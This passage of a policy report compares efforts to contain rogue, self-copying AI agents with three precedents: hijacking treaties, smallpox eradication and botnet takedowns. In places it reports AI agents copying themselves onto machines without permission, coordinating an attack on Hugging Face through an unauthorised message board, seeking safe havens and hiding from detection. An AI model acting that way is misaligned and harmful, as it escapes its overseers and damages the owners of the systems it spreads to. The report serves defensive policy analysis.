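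Neither country had an embassy in the other, so Switzerland represented the United States in Havana and Czechoslovakia represented Cuba in Washington. *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (United Nations, 1974) required each government to return anyone who hijacked the other's planes or ships, or to try them for whichever applicable offence carried the heaviest penalty. Each government also had to help the passengers continue their journey and return the plane and any ransom. Both promised to prosecute people who used their territory to prepare attacks on the other, which addressed Cuba's complaint about the exile groups. The agreement was not retroactive, so Cubans already in the United States could not be returned or tried under it for past hijackings.

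The memorandum allowed the receiving government to consider mitigating circumstances if a hijacker was wanted for strictly political reasons, was in real and imminent danger of death and had no other way out, provided the hijacker had not extorted money or injured anyone. The clause does not use the word "asylum". The State Department's *Memorandum From Serban* records that American officials described it as keeping political asylum possible in some cases, while Cuba could present it as a rule about sentencing. This ambiguity probably made it easier for both governments to sign.

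The memorandum lasted about four years. In August 1976 Cuba complained about hijacked boats, and the United States replied that it was still committed to the memorandum. On 6 October bombs destroyed a Cuban airliner off Barbados, killing all 73 people on board. Castro blamed the CIA for the bombing and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, so the memorandum ended in April 1977. Investigators linked the bombing to Cuban exiles, one of whom had once worked for the CIA, but nobody has shown that the agency ordered it.

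Castro had cancelled the agreement as a protest, but he still did not want hijackers coming to Cuba. Cuba went on jailing them. It returned two to the United States in 1980, and in 1983 it sent Washington a list of hijackers' names and sentences.

### Did the treaties end the wave?

American airlines suffered 124 hijackings or attempted hijackings between 1968 and 1972, and only one in 1973. Three measures took effect within six weeks in early 1973. US airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons from 5 January, the Montreal Convention took effect on 26 January, and the memorandum with Cuba followed on 15 February. Because the measures came so close together, it is impossible to tell from the timing what caused the drop.

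In 1978 the economist William Landes tried to separate the causes in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*. He used regressions to relate the number of US hijackings in each quarter to the probability of catching a hijacker, the probability that a captured hijacker would be imprisoned, and the length of sentences. About half the quarters had no hijackings and therefore no arrests, so he filled those gaps with estimates. He repeated the analysis using the number of days, and then the number of flights, between hijackings. In general, there were fewer hijackings when hijackers faced a higher risk of capture and punishment.

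Landes tested the view that hijacking was a fad that would have passed anyway. He added the number of foreign hijackings to his equations, reasoning that a worldwide fad would show up there too. He calculated that halving the fad between 1968 and 1972 would have prevented 19 to 23 US hijackings, while raising the probability of capture from its average of 45% to 80% would have prevented 68 to 78.

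He then used the data up to 1972 to project how many hijackings there would have been without screening if the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. He projected 41 to 60 hijackings between 1973 and the autumn of 1976, in addition to the 11 that took place. (His summary gives 67 as the upper figure, but his cost estimates use 60.) Screening was expensive, at $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented.

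Landes attributed about 55% of the prevented hijackings to searches deterring would-be hijackers and the rest to the higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun. The memorandum with Cuba can have contributed only to the higher chance of capture, and by 1972 only a quarter of hijackers were heading for Cuba. On those figures, the memorandum accounted for at most about one in nine of the prevented hijackings, or roughly five to seven.

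This probably understates Cuba's role. In 1969, 96% of US hijackers tried to reach the island. The share fell before the memorandum, and Landes thought this was because Americans were learning how Cuba treated hijackers. *Testing a rational choice model of airline hijackings* (Laura Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) likewise found that fewer hijackers headed for Cuba after it made hijacking a crime. The paper also found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced attempts, but that none of the policies studied had a significant effect on hijackings by terrorists.

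Landes's estimate for screening is less certain than it looks. It is whatever his equations could not explain by the chance of capture, so it would include anything else that discouraged hijackers from January 1973. He did not test the Hague Convention directly, but his counts allow a rough comparison. US hijackings fell from about 25 a year in 1968–1972 to 3 a year afterwards, while those elsewhere fell from about 35 to 15. The convention applied in many countries, but compulsory screening of every passenger began in the United States. The fall was much steeper there, so screening probably did more than the treaties, though they may have helped.

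Security measures against hijacking could have started sooner, but American airlines used their political influence in 1969 to block any that might inconvenience customers (Koerner, 2013, *The Skies Belong to Us*).

### Safe havens and the failure to agree on sanctions

The Hague Convention bound only the countries that joined it, and some of the countries most likely to shelter hijackers did not join. In 1972 two Americans took a Western Airlines plane and $500,000 in ransom to Algeria, according to the State Department's *U.S. Response to Hijackings by the Popular Front*. The US government had to rely on diplomatic pressure.

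The United States had wanted stronger measures since 1970, when it asked ICAO's council to approve sanctions against governments that held hijacked passengers for blackmail or protected the hijackers. According to Stevenson's *Briefing Memorandum From the Legal Adviser*, France and West Germany opposed the plan because of their relations with the Near East. The council agreed only that governments should consult each other. Irwin's committee concluded that sanctions imposed by the United States alone would harm American interests and might not work. Lebanon, for example, had not arrested the guerrillas who passed explosives to hijackers in Beirut, but punishing it would have weakened a fairly moderate government that Washington was trying to support. In 1973 a conference in Rome failed to adopt a sanctions treaty.

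Five years later, the leaders of the G7, the seven largest Western economies, tried again without a treaty. In their *Statement on Air-Hijacking* (1978), usually called the Bonn Declaration, they promised to stop all flights to and from any country that refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers or to return a hijacked plane. The threat was serious because their airlines carried about 70% of passengers in the non-communist world.

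But the policy would have been difficult to carry out. Blumenau (2016), in *The Group of 7 and International Terrorism*, found that West German officials expected to have to change 80 treaties, which would take at least eight years. France feared for its airline. British officials wondered what to do if a country prosecuted a hijacker but gave him an "absurdly small sentence" (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Questions Arising Out of the Bonn Statement on Air Hijacking*, 1978). Smaller countries resented a policy they had not helped to write, and by May 1979 only 14 had publicly joined.

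The G7 applied the declaration once, in 1981, against Afghanistan, which Western governments accused of sheltering the hijackers of a Pakistani plane. Western airlines had little business there, and the Afghan government was a Soviet client. The same year, a threat to apply the declaration helped persuade South Africa to try mercenaries who had hijacked a plane after a failed coup in the Seychelles. Blumenau calls the declaration a "paper tiger", which seems fair for countries that sheltered hijackers but mattered to Western trade or diplomacy. The South African case suggests it had some force against a government that cared about its standing in the West.

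### What carries over to rogue agents

Rivals cooperated on hijacking only when they were suffering from it at the same time. Cuba wanted an agreement on hijackers in 1961 and the United States wanted one in 1969, but each time the other would not agree. A government whose companies' AI agents break into foreign systems may also be slow to seek an agreement as long as its own systems are safe. An outbreak that hit every large country at once could remove this obstacle, provided none believed another had started it on purpose.

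Governments could also avoid arguments about motive, as the conventions did. A treaty could define an event, such as an AI agent copying itself onto machines without their owners' permission, and require the same response whether the cause was a crime or a failed test. Governments could start even more modestly by helping each other clean infected machines before they agree on who is to blame. The United States and Cuba did something similar starting with their 1961 deal, returning each other's planes for years before they agreed on what to do with the hijackers.

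The duty to extradite or prosecute transfers less well to AI incidents. Once a hijacked plane lands, one government can arrest the hijacker, and everyone knows which one. A rogue agent, by contrast, may be running in dozens of countries with nobody to arrest in any of them, and the Medicare breach showed that a government can be unaware of an intrusion for months. The duty would still be useful against a criminal who deliberately released an agent, and the cybercrime treaties contain a version of it. After an accidental escape, prosecutors would face the same difficulty over intent as in Australia.

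Passenger screening may be the more useful precedent. The United States imposed it at its own airports without needing consent from Cuba or the Soviet Union. The closest equivalent for AI agents is secure isolation during testing, which the few governments with leading developers on their territory could make compulsory. They would have to overcome resistance from the companies, as the United States did with the airlines, and the rule would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

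## Smallpox eradication: containment that depends on the least able country

The United States had eliminated smallpox at home by the middle of the twentieth century, but it could not safely stop vaccinating Americans while the disease survived abroad. It could screen airline passengers at its own airports without asking other governments, but ending vaccination safely required eradicating smallpox everywhere, including in Ethiopia and Bangladesh, which had weak health services and were at times at war. An outbreak of self-copying agents might pose a similar problem, because copies that survive in one country can spread to the others again.

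### Three ways of supplying a public good

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not help to pay for it. Economists used to assume that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other possibilities. If xᵢ is the contribution of country i and X is the amount that every country enjoys, the three rules are:

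- Sum of efforts: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way, since a tonne counts the same wherever it is saved.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in where the wall is lowest.
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). If one country deflects an asteroid, the others need do nothing.

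With a weakest-link good, a country that does less than the others reduces its own benefit too, so it has little to gain by leaving the work to them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this on volunteers and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. This is encouraging for containment, but we can learn little from it about countries that want to contribute and can't.

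In *Global Disease Eradication*, the economist Scott Barrett combined the weakest-link rule with epidemiology. His model uses R₀, the number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune, each case leads to (1 − p)R₀ new ones, so the disease dies out once p reaches 1 − 1/R₀. For polio, with an R₀ of about 6, the threshold is 83%. Every country where the disease circulates has to reach this level, so eradication requires min(p₁, …, pₙ) ≥ 1 − 1/R₀.

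Barrett showed that countries may fail to eradicate a disease even if all of them are able to eliminate it. Once the others have done so, the last country no longer imports infections. It may decide that tolerating a low level of disease costs less than eliminating it, because it ignores the benefit to the other countries, which could then stop vaccinating. Barrett argued that in such cases governments need strong international institutions to enforce an agreement.

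### Soviet vaccine and American money

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox to the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO). He offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. No Soviet delegation had attended the assembly since WHO's founding ten years earlier. The historian Erez Manela describes practical and political motives for the proposal in *A Pox on Your Narrative*. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936 but still had hundreds of cases a year, because the disease kept crossing its borders from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. The Soviets also resented WHO's malaria campaign, which the United States largely funded and in which they had no role.

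The assembly endorsed the idea in 1959 but provided almost no money. Until 1966, WHO had only five full-time employees working on smallpox in the field, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. By 1965, the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show a commitment to international cooperation, and he offered American help to end smallpox by 1975. He warned in his statement that "as long as smallpox exists anywhere in the world, no country is safe". At home, his officials defended health aid as a weapon against communism.

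WHO's intensified campaign began in January 1967, after the assembly had approved its budget by two votes. Smallpox was still killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year and was endemic in 31 countries. The Soviets had wanted a Russian to run the campaign, but the job went to an American, Donald Henderson. He took care to credit the Soviets with the idea, and when some of their vaccine proved faulty, he dealt with it privately. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the analysis of samples. American and Soviet diplomats in the affected countries pressed officials who were obstructing the work.

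WHO at first relied on mass vaccination. Its teams then found it more effective to search for cases, isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. A country could therefore stop the disease without reaching Barrett's threshold everywhere, but it still needed a great deal of help. In Ethiopia, during a civil war, the campaign used tens of thousands of health workers and eventually helicopters.

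Refugees from the fighting carried smallpox back into Somalia. In October 1977, a family in the port of Merca asked Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old hospital cook, for directions. Two of their children had smallpox, according to *The world's last smallpox patient* (Anyiam-Osigwe, 2021). Maalin became the last person to catch the disease naturally, and he recovered.

Some governments had concealed smallpox cases, so countries would not stop vaccinating on each other's word alone. WHO sent 22 commissions of independent scientists to 63 countries, at least two years after the last known case in each area. Fenner, Henderson and colleagues write in the official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), that Indonesia set a precedent by letting its commission go anywhere, see any record and question anyone. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

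### Who paid, and why money was always short

International spending from 1967 to 1979 came to $98 million, about a third of it from WHO's regular budget. The affected countries spent about $200 million. They would have spent most of that on controlling smallpox anyway, according to remarks by Henderson quoted in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper on lessons for malaria.

The official history's chapter on the campaign, *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, credits the United States with $25.0 million, Sweden with $15.7 million and the Soviet Union with $8.8 million. These figures understate the Soviet share because donors usually valued vaccine at less than it cost to make. The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979, and the United States gave about 190 million. Vaccine cost $30 to $40 per thousand doses to make in industrialised countries,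 so the Soviet doses were worth $42 million to $56 million. Some of those doses were given before 1967, but the Soviet Union may well have been the largest donor.

Rich countries had a strong financial reason to help eradicate smallpox. In 1968 the United States spent about $150 million protecting itself from a disease it no longer had, mostly on vaccinations and the working time lost to them. Nine Americans died from the vaccine that year. At its 1968 rate of spending, the United States could have paid the entire international bill for eradication and recovered the money within about eight months of stopping vaccination.

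Yet the campaign nearly ran out of money. In February 1976, when the only known cases were in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that WHO could not fund the work there beyond April or May. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had stopped contributing because it was disappointed with the malaria campaign. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculates that the worldwide benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1, and finds it puzzling that donors held back. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* draws one possible explanation from his work, which is that each donor expected the others to pay and no lobby campaigned for eradication. Eradication was a weakest-link good, but aid to the weakest countries depended on the total that donors gave. A dollar from Sweden did as much as a dollar from the United States, so each donor was tempted to wait for another.

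### Polio and the last holdouts

Governments began a campaign to eradicate polio in 1988 and planned to finish in 12 years. Wild polio is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had recorded 42 cases by 23 October 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan officials attribute the increase to refugees returning from Pakistan. Pakistan is doing better, with six cases by early October, five of them in one province (Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*). Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025 and an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s (Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026*).

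These countries do not fit Barrett's description of a last country that prefers to stop short of eradication. Pakistan ran four nationwide vaccination campaigns in the first nine months of 2026 and reached more than 45 million children. It struggles to reach the remaining children where the state is weak and many people distrust vaccinators.

Foreign governments contributed to that distrust. In 2011 the CIA used a hepatitis vaccination campaign as cover while searching for Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. The next year, militant leaders banned polio vaccination in areas they controlled, partly because they suspected the vaccinators of spying. A government that offered to remove rogue agents from another country's computers would face similar suspicion, with some reason, because the access needed to remove an agent is also useful for spying.

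Polio is also harder to find than smallpox. Almost everyone who caught smallpox developed a visible rash, while most people infected with polio have no obvious symptoms, and the virus can circulate for long periods without paralysing anyone. A rogue agent that hides on a machine would be more like polio. Governments could wrongly believe they had cleared their networks, and those that had cleared them would find it difficult to prove this to other governments.

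According to *Challenges to global measles eradication*, missed deadlines in the polio eradication campaign raised spending and made donors reluctant to support a campaign against measles.

### Two illustrations of containment

The numbers in these examples are invented to show how the theory works. They are not forecasts.

**Illustration 1: every country has to succeed.** Suppose each of the UN's 193 member states has a 0.99 probability of containing the agents on its territory, and that the outcomes are independent. The probability that all succeed is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. If each state's probability is 0.999, the figure rises to about 82%.

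A single state with a 0.5 probability of success would keep the total below 50%, however well the others did. The arithmetic supports helping the weakest countries first, because raising that state to 0.99 would almost double the chance of complete success, while raising another state from 0.99 to 1 would increase it by only about 1%.

The example is probably too pessimistic. Countries use much of the same software and the same security companies, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, which makes success everywhere more likely than the calculation implies. They could also try again, as WHO did in countries where smallpox returned.

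**Illustration 2: some countries are safe havens.** Suppose each copy of an agent in a safe haven makes three more copies, on average, before someone removes it, and each copy elsewhere makes 0.5. If new copies land at random on suitable machines, and a share s of those machines is in havens, the average copy makes 3s + 0.5(1 − s) more. This equals 1 when s = 0.2. If havens hold less than 20% of the machines, the outbreak eventually dies out, even if the havens do not improve.

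But agents might seek out havens. If every new copy went to one, the 20% threshold would no longer apply. The outbreak would triple with each generation until the havens' machines ran out, even if havens held only 1% of all machines. The outbreak could also sustain itself with less precise targeting, as long as more than a third of the copies made in a haven stayed there, since three times one third is one. This might happen just because agents infected other devices on the same local network.

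### How far the theory fits rogue agents

Economists have applied the same three rules to computer security, where the safety of a shared system may depend on total effort, on the most careful user or on the least careful. Others have applied ideas about public goods to AI. The research group AI Impacts (2016) used a typology that includes best-shot and weakest-link goods, as well as goods that countries supply by holding back, such as nuclear non-proliferation. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises a review of research on how people and organisations might act together on AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. This work is mostly about developing AI safely, and an outbreak would raise somewhat different problems.

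Removing every copy everywhere would clearly be a weakest-link good, but protecting one's own country would be less so. In the second illustration, copies outside the havens die out unless new ones keep arriving. Each arrival leads to two copies in total, counting itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), so if other countries blocked 90% of the copies coming out of a haven, they would have 90% fewer infections, whether or not the haven cooperated. Before 1967, rich countries protected themselves from smallpox abroad in much this way, by vaccinating their own people and checking travellers.

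Cutting off a haven's network would be a crude way to do this, because it would also cut off the country's hospitals and businesses and could stop defenders there from downloading the tools they needed. Agents might get around the block through machines in a third country. Governments might isolate a small, poor country, but they could hardly do the same to the United States or China.

The number of countries that must contain an agent also depends on the hardware it needs. The most capable models need specialised chips, and most of those are in large data centres in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. If only ten countries had suitable machines, the probability of success everywhere would be 90% in the first illustration, instead of 14%. The owners of those data centres could also do much of the containment work. But if small models become able to spread between household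 devices, as Anthropic has warned they may, almost every country will have machines that can host them.

Detection tools are closer to a best-shot good, because one country or company could develop a good tool and give it to everyone. The smallpox campaign benefited from a similar invention, a two-pronged needle that cost half a cent, could be reused hundreds of times and made a vial of vaccine go four times as far. AI rivals may be willing to share some of this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that they can cooperate on verification and risk evaluation with little loss of competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. Detection tools are harder to share, since publishing one might help an agent or its operator to evade it. Someone would also have to run the tool in every affected country, so containment would still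 depend on the least able one.

The comparison with smallpox is least convincing on whether success would last. Smallpox had no animal host, so once the last patient recovered, the virus could not return from nature. Open-weight models would remain on many computers after an outbreak, and anyone could use one to start another, much as criminals have rebuilt botnets after police takedowns. Countries could therefore never stop paying for protection, so they would miss the saving that was the main financial return on eradicating smallpox. Rich countries would still gain from helping poorer ones remove rogue agents, because fewer copies would reach them. But they would have to fund that help indefinitely, and WHO struggled to keep donors interested in smallpox for more than about six years, even with an end in sight.

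## Police takedowns of botnets, from GameOver Zeus to Operation Endgame

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals or a state control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Botnets resemble an outbreak of rogue AI agents because the harmful software runs on private computers in many countries at once. Police forces have worked together against botnets for more than a decade and have become good at taking them down. But many botnets return within a year, often because their builders live in a country that will not arrest them.

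### How a takedown works

A takedown is a coordinated operation that cuts harmful software off from its servers, domains or operators. A full one has five steps.

1. **Mapping the network.** Investigators take the malicious software apart to learn which servers it contacts and how. If they can copy one of those servers, they learn much more.

2. **Seizing servers and domain names.** Police in each country take over the servers on their own territory. They try to act on the same day, because criminals who get a warning will move to new servers.

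3. **Sinkholing.** Police or a security company redirect the infected computers to a server of their own, called a sinkhole. The computers keep asking for orders but no longer get any from the criminals. The sinkhole also records their internet addresses, so that national cybersecurity teams can warn the owners.

4. **Removing the software.** A sinkholed computer is still infected. Police who have captured the botnet's update system can use it to send out code that disables or deletes the malicious software.

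5. **Arresting or naming the operators.** Where police cannot make an arrest, prosecutors can publish charges, which at least makes foreign travel risky. Seized records can also lead to customers. Police detained several users of a botnet called SmokeLoader after finding them in a database from an earlier takedown, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in 'Operation Endgame' follow-up sting*.

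### Why peer-to-peer botnets are harder to break

Seizing servers works only if the botnet depends on them. In March 2012 Microsoft took over the domains behind dozens of botnets that ran on Zeus, a program that steals bank passwords. The cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2014) reports that this had no effect on the newest version, in which infected computers passed orders to each other. Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues suggest in *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here* that the criminals adopted this peer-to-peer design because defenders kept blocking their servers.

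In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues model such a botnet as a directed graph. Each computer is a point, with an arrow to every computer whose address it keeps in its "peer list". Removing one computer achieves little because orders can take another route. But the computers have to exchange messages, and they cannot verify each other's identity without some central authority, so a defender can pose as an infected computer and hand out false addresses. The defender can use this to redirect every arrow to their own machine, which is called sinkholing, or to remove enough arrows that the botnet splits into parts that cannot reach each other.

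Botnet operators had built in defenses against takedowns. Zeus blacklisted machines that contacted it too often, a botnet called Sality gave its peers reputation scores, and several botnets could recover through backup channels. Some also accepted only orders signed with the operator's secret key, so defenders could isolate the infected computers but could not order them to delete anything. Rossow and colleagues found that estimates of a botnet's size based on its computers' peer lists could be too low by a factor of 100.

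The Sality botnet ran as a peer-to-peer network for more than 18 years before it was disrupted on 31 August 2026. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, describes how the security company CrowdStrike isolated more than 15,000 computers by planting false addresses in the botnet's peer lists, while authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania seized domains. Sality had controlled up to a million machines at its peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), so it had already shrunk by about 98% before the takedown.

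### GameOver Zeus, 2014

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States. The FBI put the losses at more than $100 million. Police from the United States and 11 other countries joined the operation against it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware*. CrowdStrike (2014), which helped with the operation, reported that preparation took months.

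*Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks* describes how the GameOver Zeus takedown unfolded. On 7 May 2014, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk. They acted just in time, because separatists held an independence referendum in Donetsk four days later and Ukraine soon lost control of the city. On 19 May, American prosecutors obtained sealed charges against a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, and on 28 May a court allowed them to redirect the infected computers. Seizures in seven countries began on 30 May. The criminals tried to win back control over the weekend, but the FBI and its partners freed more than 300,000 computers.

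Nobody arrested Bogachev, who lived on Russia's Black Sea coast. The FBI offered $3 million for his capture, more than for any other cybercriminal at the time, according to Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist*.

### Emotet, 2021

Emotet began in 2014 as another program for stealing bank passwords. Its operators later rented it out to other criminals, who used it to install their own software, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took part in the takedown, according to *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) by Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. The investigation took two years and led to two arrests, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021).

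In January 2021 police took control of the Emotet botnet's several hundred servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that police replaced Emotet's software on servers in their own countries with their own file, which infected computers then downloaded as a routine update. The file cut each computer's link to the criminals. On 25 April German police used the same infrastructure to uninstall Emotet.

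About 1.6 million computers had been part of the Emotet botnet during the previous ten months, only about 45,000 of them in the United States. The FBI told authorities in more than 50 countries which IP addresses on their territory Emotet had compromised. Most of the countries that benefited had therefore taken no part in the takedown and only had to follow up on the addresses they were given.

### Operation Endgame, 2024–2026

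Operation Endgame is a continuing campaign against the programs that criminals use to get into computers before they steal data or install ransomware. Investigators started it in 2022, two years before the first seizures, according to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP, 2025). The figures below come mainly from Fortune (2024); Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) and *Operation Endgame continues* (2026); Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*; and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

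| Phase | Main participating countries | Servers | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 7 | More than 100 | 4 (Ukraine and Armenia) |
| May 2025 | 7 | More than 300 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | 10 or 11 | 1,025 | 1 (Greece) |
| June 2026 | 8 | 326 | None reported |
| November 2026 | 9 | 235 | None announced |

Police took down or disrupted about 2,000 servers but arrested few people during the action weeks. Most of the suspects named in the 2025 warrants were Russian citizens.

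In the November 2026 phase, police targeted three programs. They seized 120 servers that controlled CastleRAT, which gives criminals remote control of a computer. They also cleaned 681 websites that were spreading Gootloader and took down 102 servers used by StealC, a password stealer they had already targeted in June.

### How soon botnets come back

| Botnet | Takedown | What happened next | Time |
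|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | May 2014 | Criminals send out a new version | 6 weeks |
| TrickBot | October 2020 | It tops a monthly ranking of malicious software | 7 months |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Criminals begin rebuilding it | Almost 10 months |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | It resurfaces | Within 6 months |
| StealC | June 2026 | Police find and remove new servers | Within 5 months |

The table lists only botnets that came back, so it does not show how often takedowns fail. Some of these botnets did not fully recover. Sophos reported that the new version of GameOver Zeus no longer used peer-to-peer control and that defenders still held the old network. The Hacker News put Emotet at about 130,000 computers in 179 countries some months after its return, or 8% of its earlier size.

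Emotet's return in November 2021 surprised specialists because police had wiped it from the computers they could reach. Its operators rebuilt it with the help of TrickBot, another botnet, which had survived an incomplete takedown in October 2020. A group of companies had shut down 94% of TrickBot's core servers, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 new victims in the next 11 months. TrickBot then began installing Emotet on computers it controlled.

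Police seem to have rightly moved from single decisive raids toward routine maintenance. In June 2026 they and Microsoft attacked both StealC and Amadey, a program that often installs it, and Operation Endgame's website calls this a new approach. According to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026), the Dutch police have watched for new StealC servers ever since and removed 80 of the 102 taken down by November.

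### Russia's absence and the REvil arrests

Russia, where many of the suspects lived, took part in none of these operations and had little to gain from them. GameOver Zeus could imitate the websites of more than 700 financial institutions, and Krebs on Security (2014) noted that none were banks in Russia or the former Soviet satellites. Researchers later found that someone had also used the botnet to search computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for government secrets, which suggests that Bogachev may have been useful to Russian intelligence.

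The United States had tried to work with Russia before. American, British, Russian and Ukrainian police planned joint raids for 29 September 2010, with Bogachev among the main targets (*Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine's failed cybercrime investigation*, MIT Technology Review, 2021). The plan went wrong, and GameOver Zeus appeared a year later.

REvil, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, was a better test. In 2021 it attacked the meat company JBS and then the software company Kaseya, through which it reached hundreds of other businesses. President Biden pressed President Putin to act, and officials from the two countries began regular talks on ransomware. On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's security service, announced that, at the request of the United States, it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members of REvil. An American official said one of the men arrested was behind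 the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast.

Russia was massing troops near Ukraine at the time, and hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites on the day of the announcement. The Kremlin may have wanted to show Washington what it would lose in a confrontation. Russia invaded on 24 February, and in April a Russian security official said that the United States had closed the two countries' channel on cybersecurity. Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the suspects, mainly over payment-card fraud, with little attention to REvil's attacks on American companies. Four of them went free at sentencing because they had already served their sentences in custody.

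The arrests show that Russia could act against ransomware suspects within months when its leaders wanted to. But cooperation depended almost entirely on relations between the two governments. Cuba kept jailing hijackers after cancelling its agreement with the United States, because it did not want them in Cuba. Russia had no such reason to pursue criminals who mostly attacked foreigners.

### Changing private computers abroad

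When the German police uninstalled Emotet, they changed software on private computers in countries that had not agreed to the operation. The January action raised the same problem, and the Justice Department's description reads like a legal defence. According to the department, police altered files only on servers in their own countries, the infected computers fetched the new file themselves, and the operation left the owners' information alone. The obvious reply is that the police knew their file would change how computers abroad worked, and that neither the owners nor their governments had consented.

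Governments disagree about whether entering a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty. Britain holds that no general rule of sovereignty forbids it, while France has said that an intrusion with effects on French territory may violate its sovereignty. Yet in 2019 French police removed the Retadup malware from about 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America, and France later took part in the Emotet operation.

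In 2023 the FBI took down Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers. Courthouse News reported that the FBI, acting under a search warrant, redirected the computers to its own servers and instructed them to download an uninstaller. Only about 200,000 of them appeared to be in the United States, and an American warrant has no force elsewhere. Six European countries joined the operation and could approve action on their own territory, but other infected computers were in countries that had approved nothing.

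Foreign governments do not seem to have objected in public to these removals, probably because the code did no obvious harm and no government wants to defend a botnet. They might be less accepting if a rival did the same. If Chinese police sent removal code to computers in American hospitals, US officials would probably treat it as an attack until they had analyzed the code, and perhaps even after that.

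### Which steps would work against rogue agents

Sinkholing works because an ordinary infected computer does nothing new without orders. A rogue agent already has a goal and can plan for itself, so isolating it might slow it down without stopping it. But if the agent's model runs on a company's servers, the company can cut it off.

Agents that work together would be easier to disrupt. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board. Defenders could seize such a board or fill it with false messages, as CrowdStrike did with Sality's peer lists. They could also use it to find where the agents were running.

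Removal code would be much harder to deliver, because there might be no update system to capture. Defenders could sometimes get into a computer through the weakness the agent had used, delete the agent and fix the weakness. But this would mean breaking into each computer, which is more intrusive than waiting for it to download a file. Governments that tolerated the Emotet operation might well object to this.

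Renting new machines takes money, so police could look for an agent's funds. They seized more than €3 million in cryptocurrency during the May 2025 phase of Endgame. Cloud companies could also close accounts and check new customers more carefully. An agent with money left could open an account with another company within minutes, so police and cloud companies would have to continue this work for as long as the agents kept running. The Dutch police have found that their work against StealC has to continue in the same way.

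If nobody were directing an AI agent, police would have nobody to arrest, but cooperation might be easier if Moscow and Washington both believed this. No criminal gang would be waiting to rebuild the network, and Russia would have no suspects to protect. Russia would probably also have victims of its own, because the agent would have little reason to avoid Russian banks, which the criminals behind GameOver Zeus left alone.

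Speed is a serious problem because the three big operations took between several months and two years to prepare, while the self-copying model in Air and colleagues' experiment reached three other countries in under three hours. Police could save some time by using the 24/7 contact network that the cybercrime treaties provide for, but they could hardly complete a two-year investigation in a week.

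Sending each country a list of infected addresses is faster, needs no access to anyone's computers, and can involve far more governments. In an operation from July 2025 to January 2026, police from 72 countries and territories took down more than 45,000 malicious addresses and servers, according to INTERPOL's *45,000 malicious IP addresses taken down in international cyber operation* (2026). A list helps only if someone can detect the agents and the receiving country is able and willing to clean its machines.

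## Company-led action, from the Conficker Working Group to lawsuits over AI abuse

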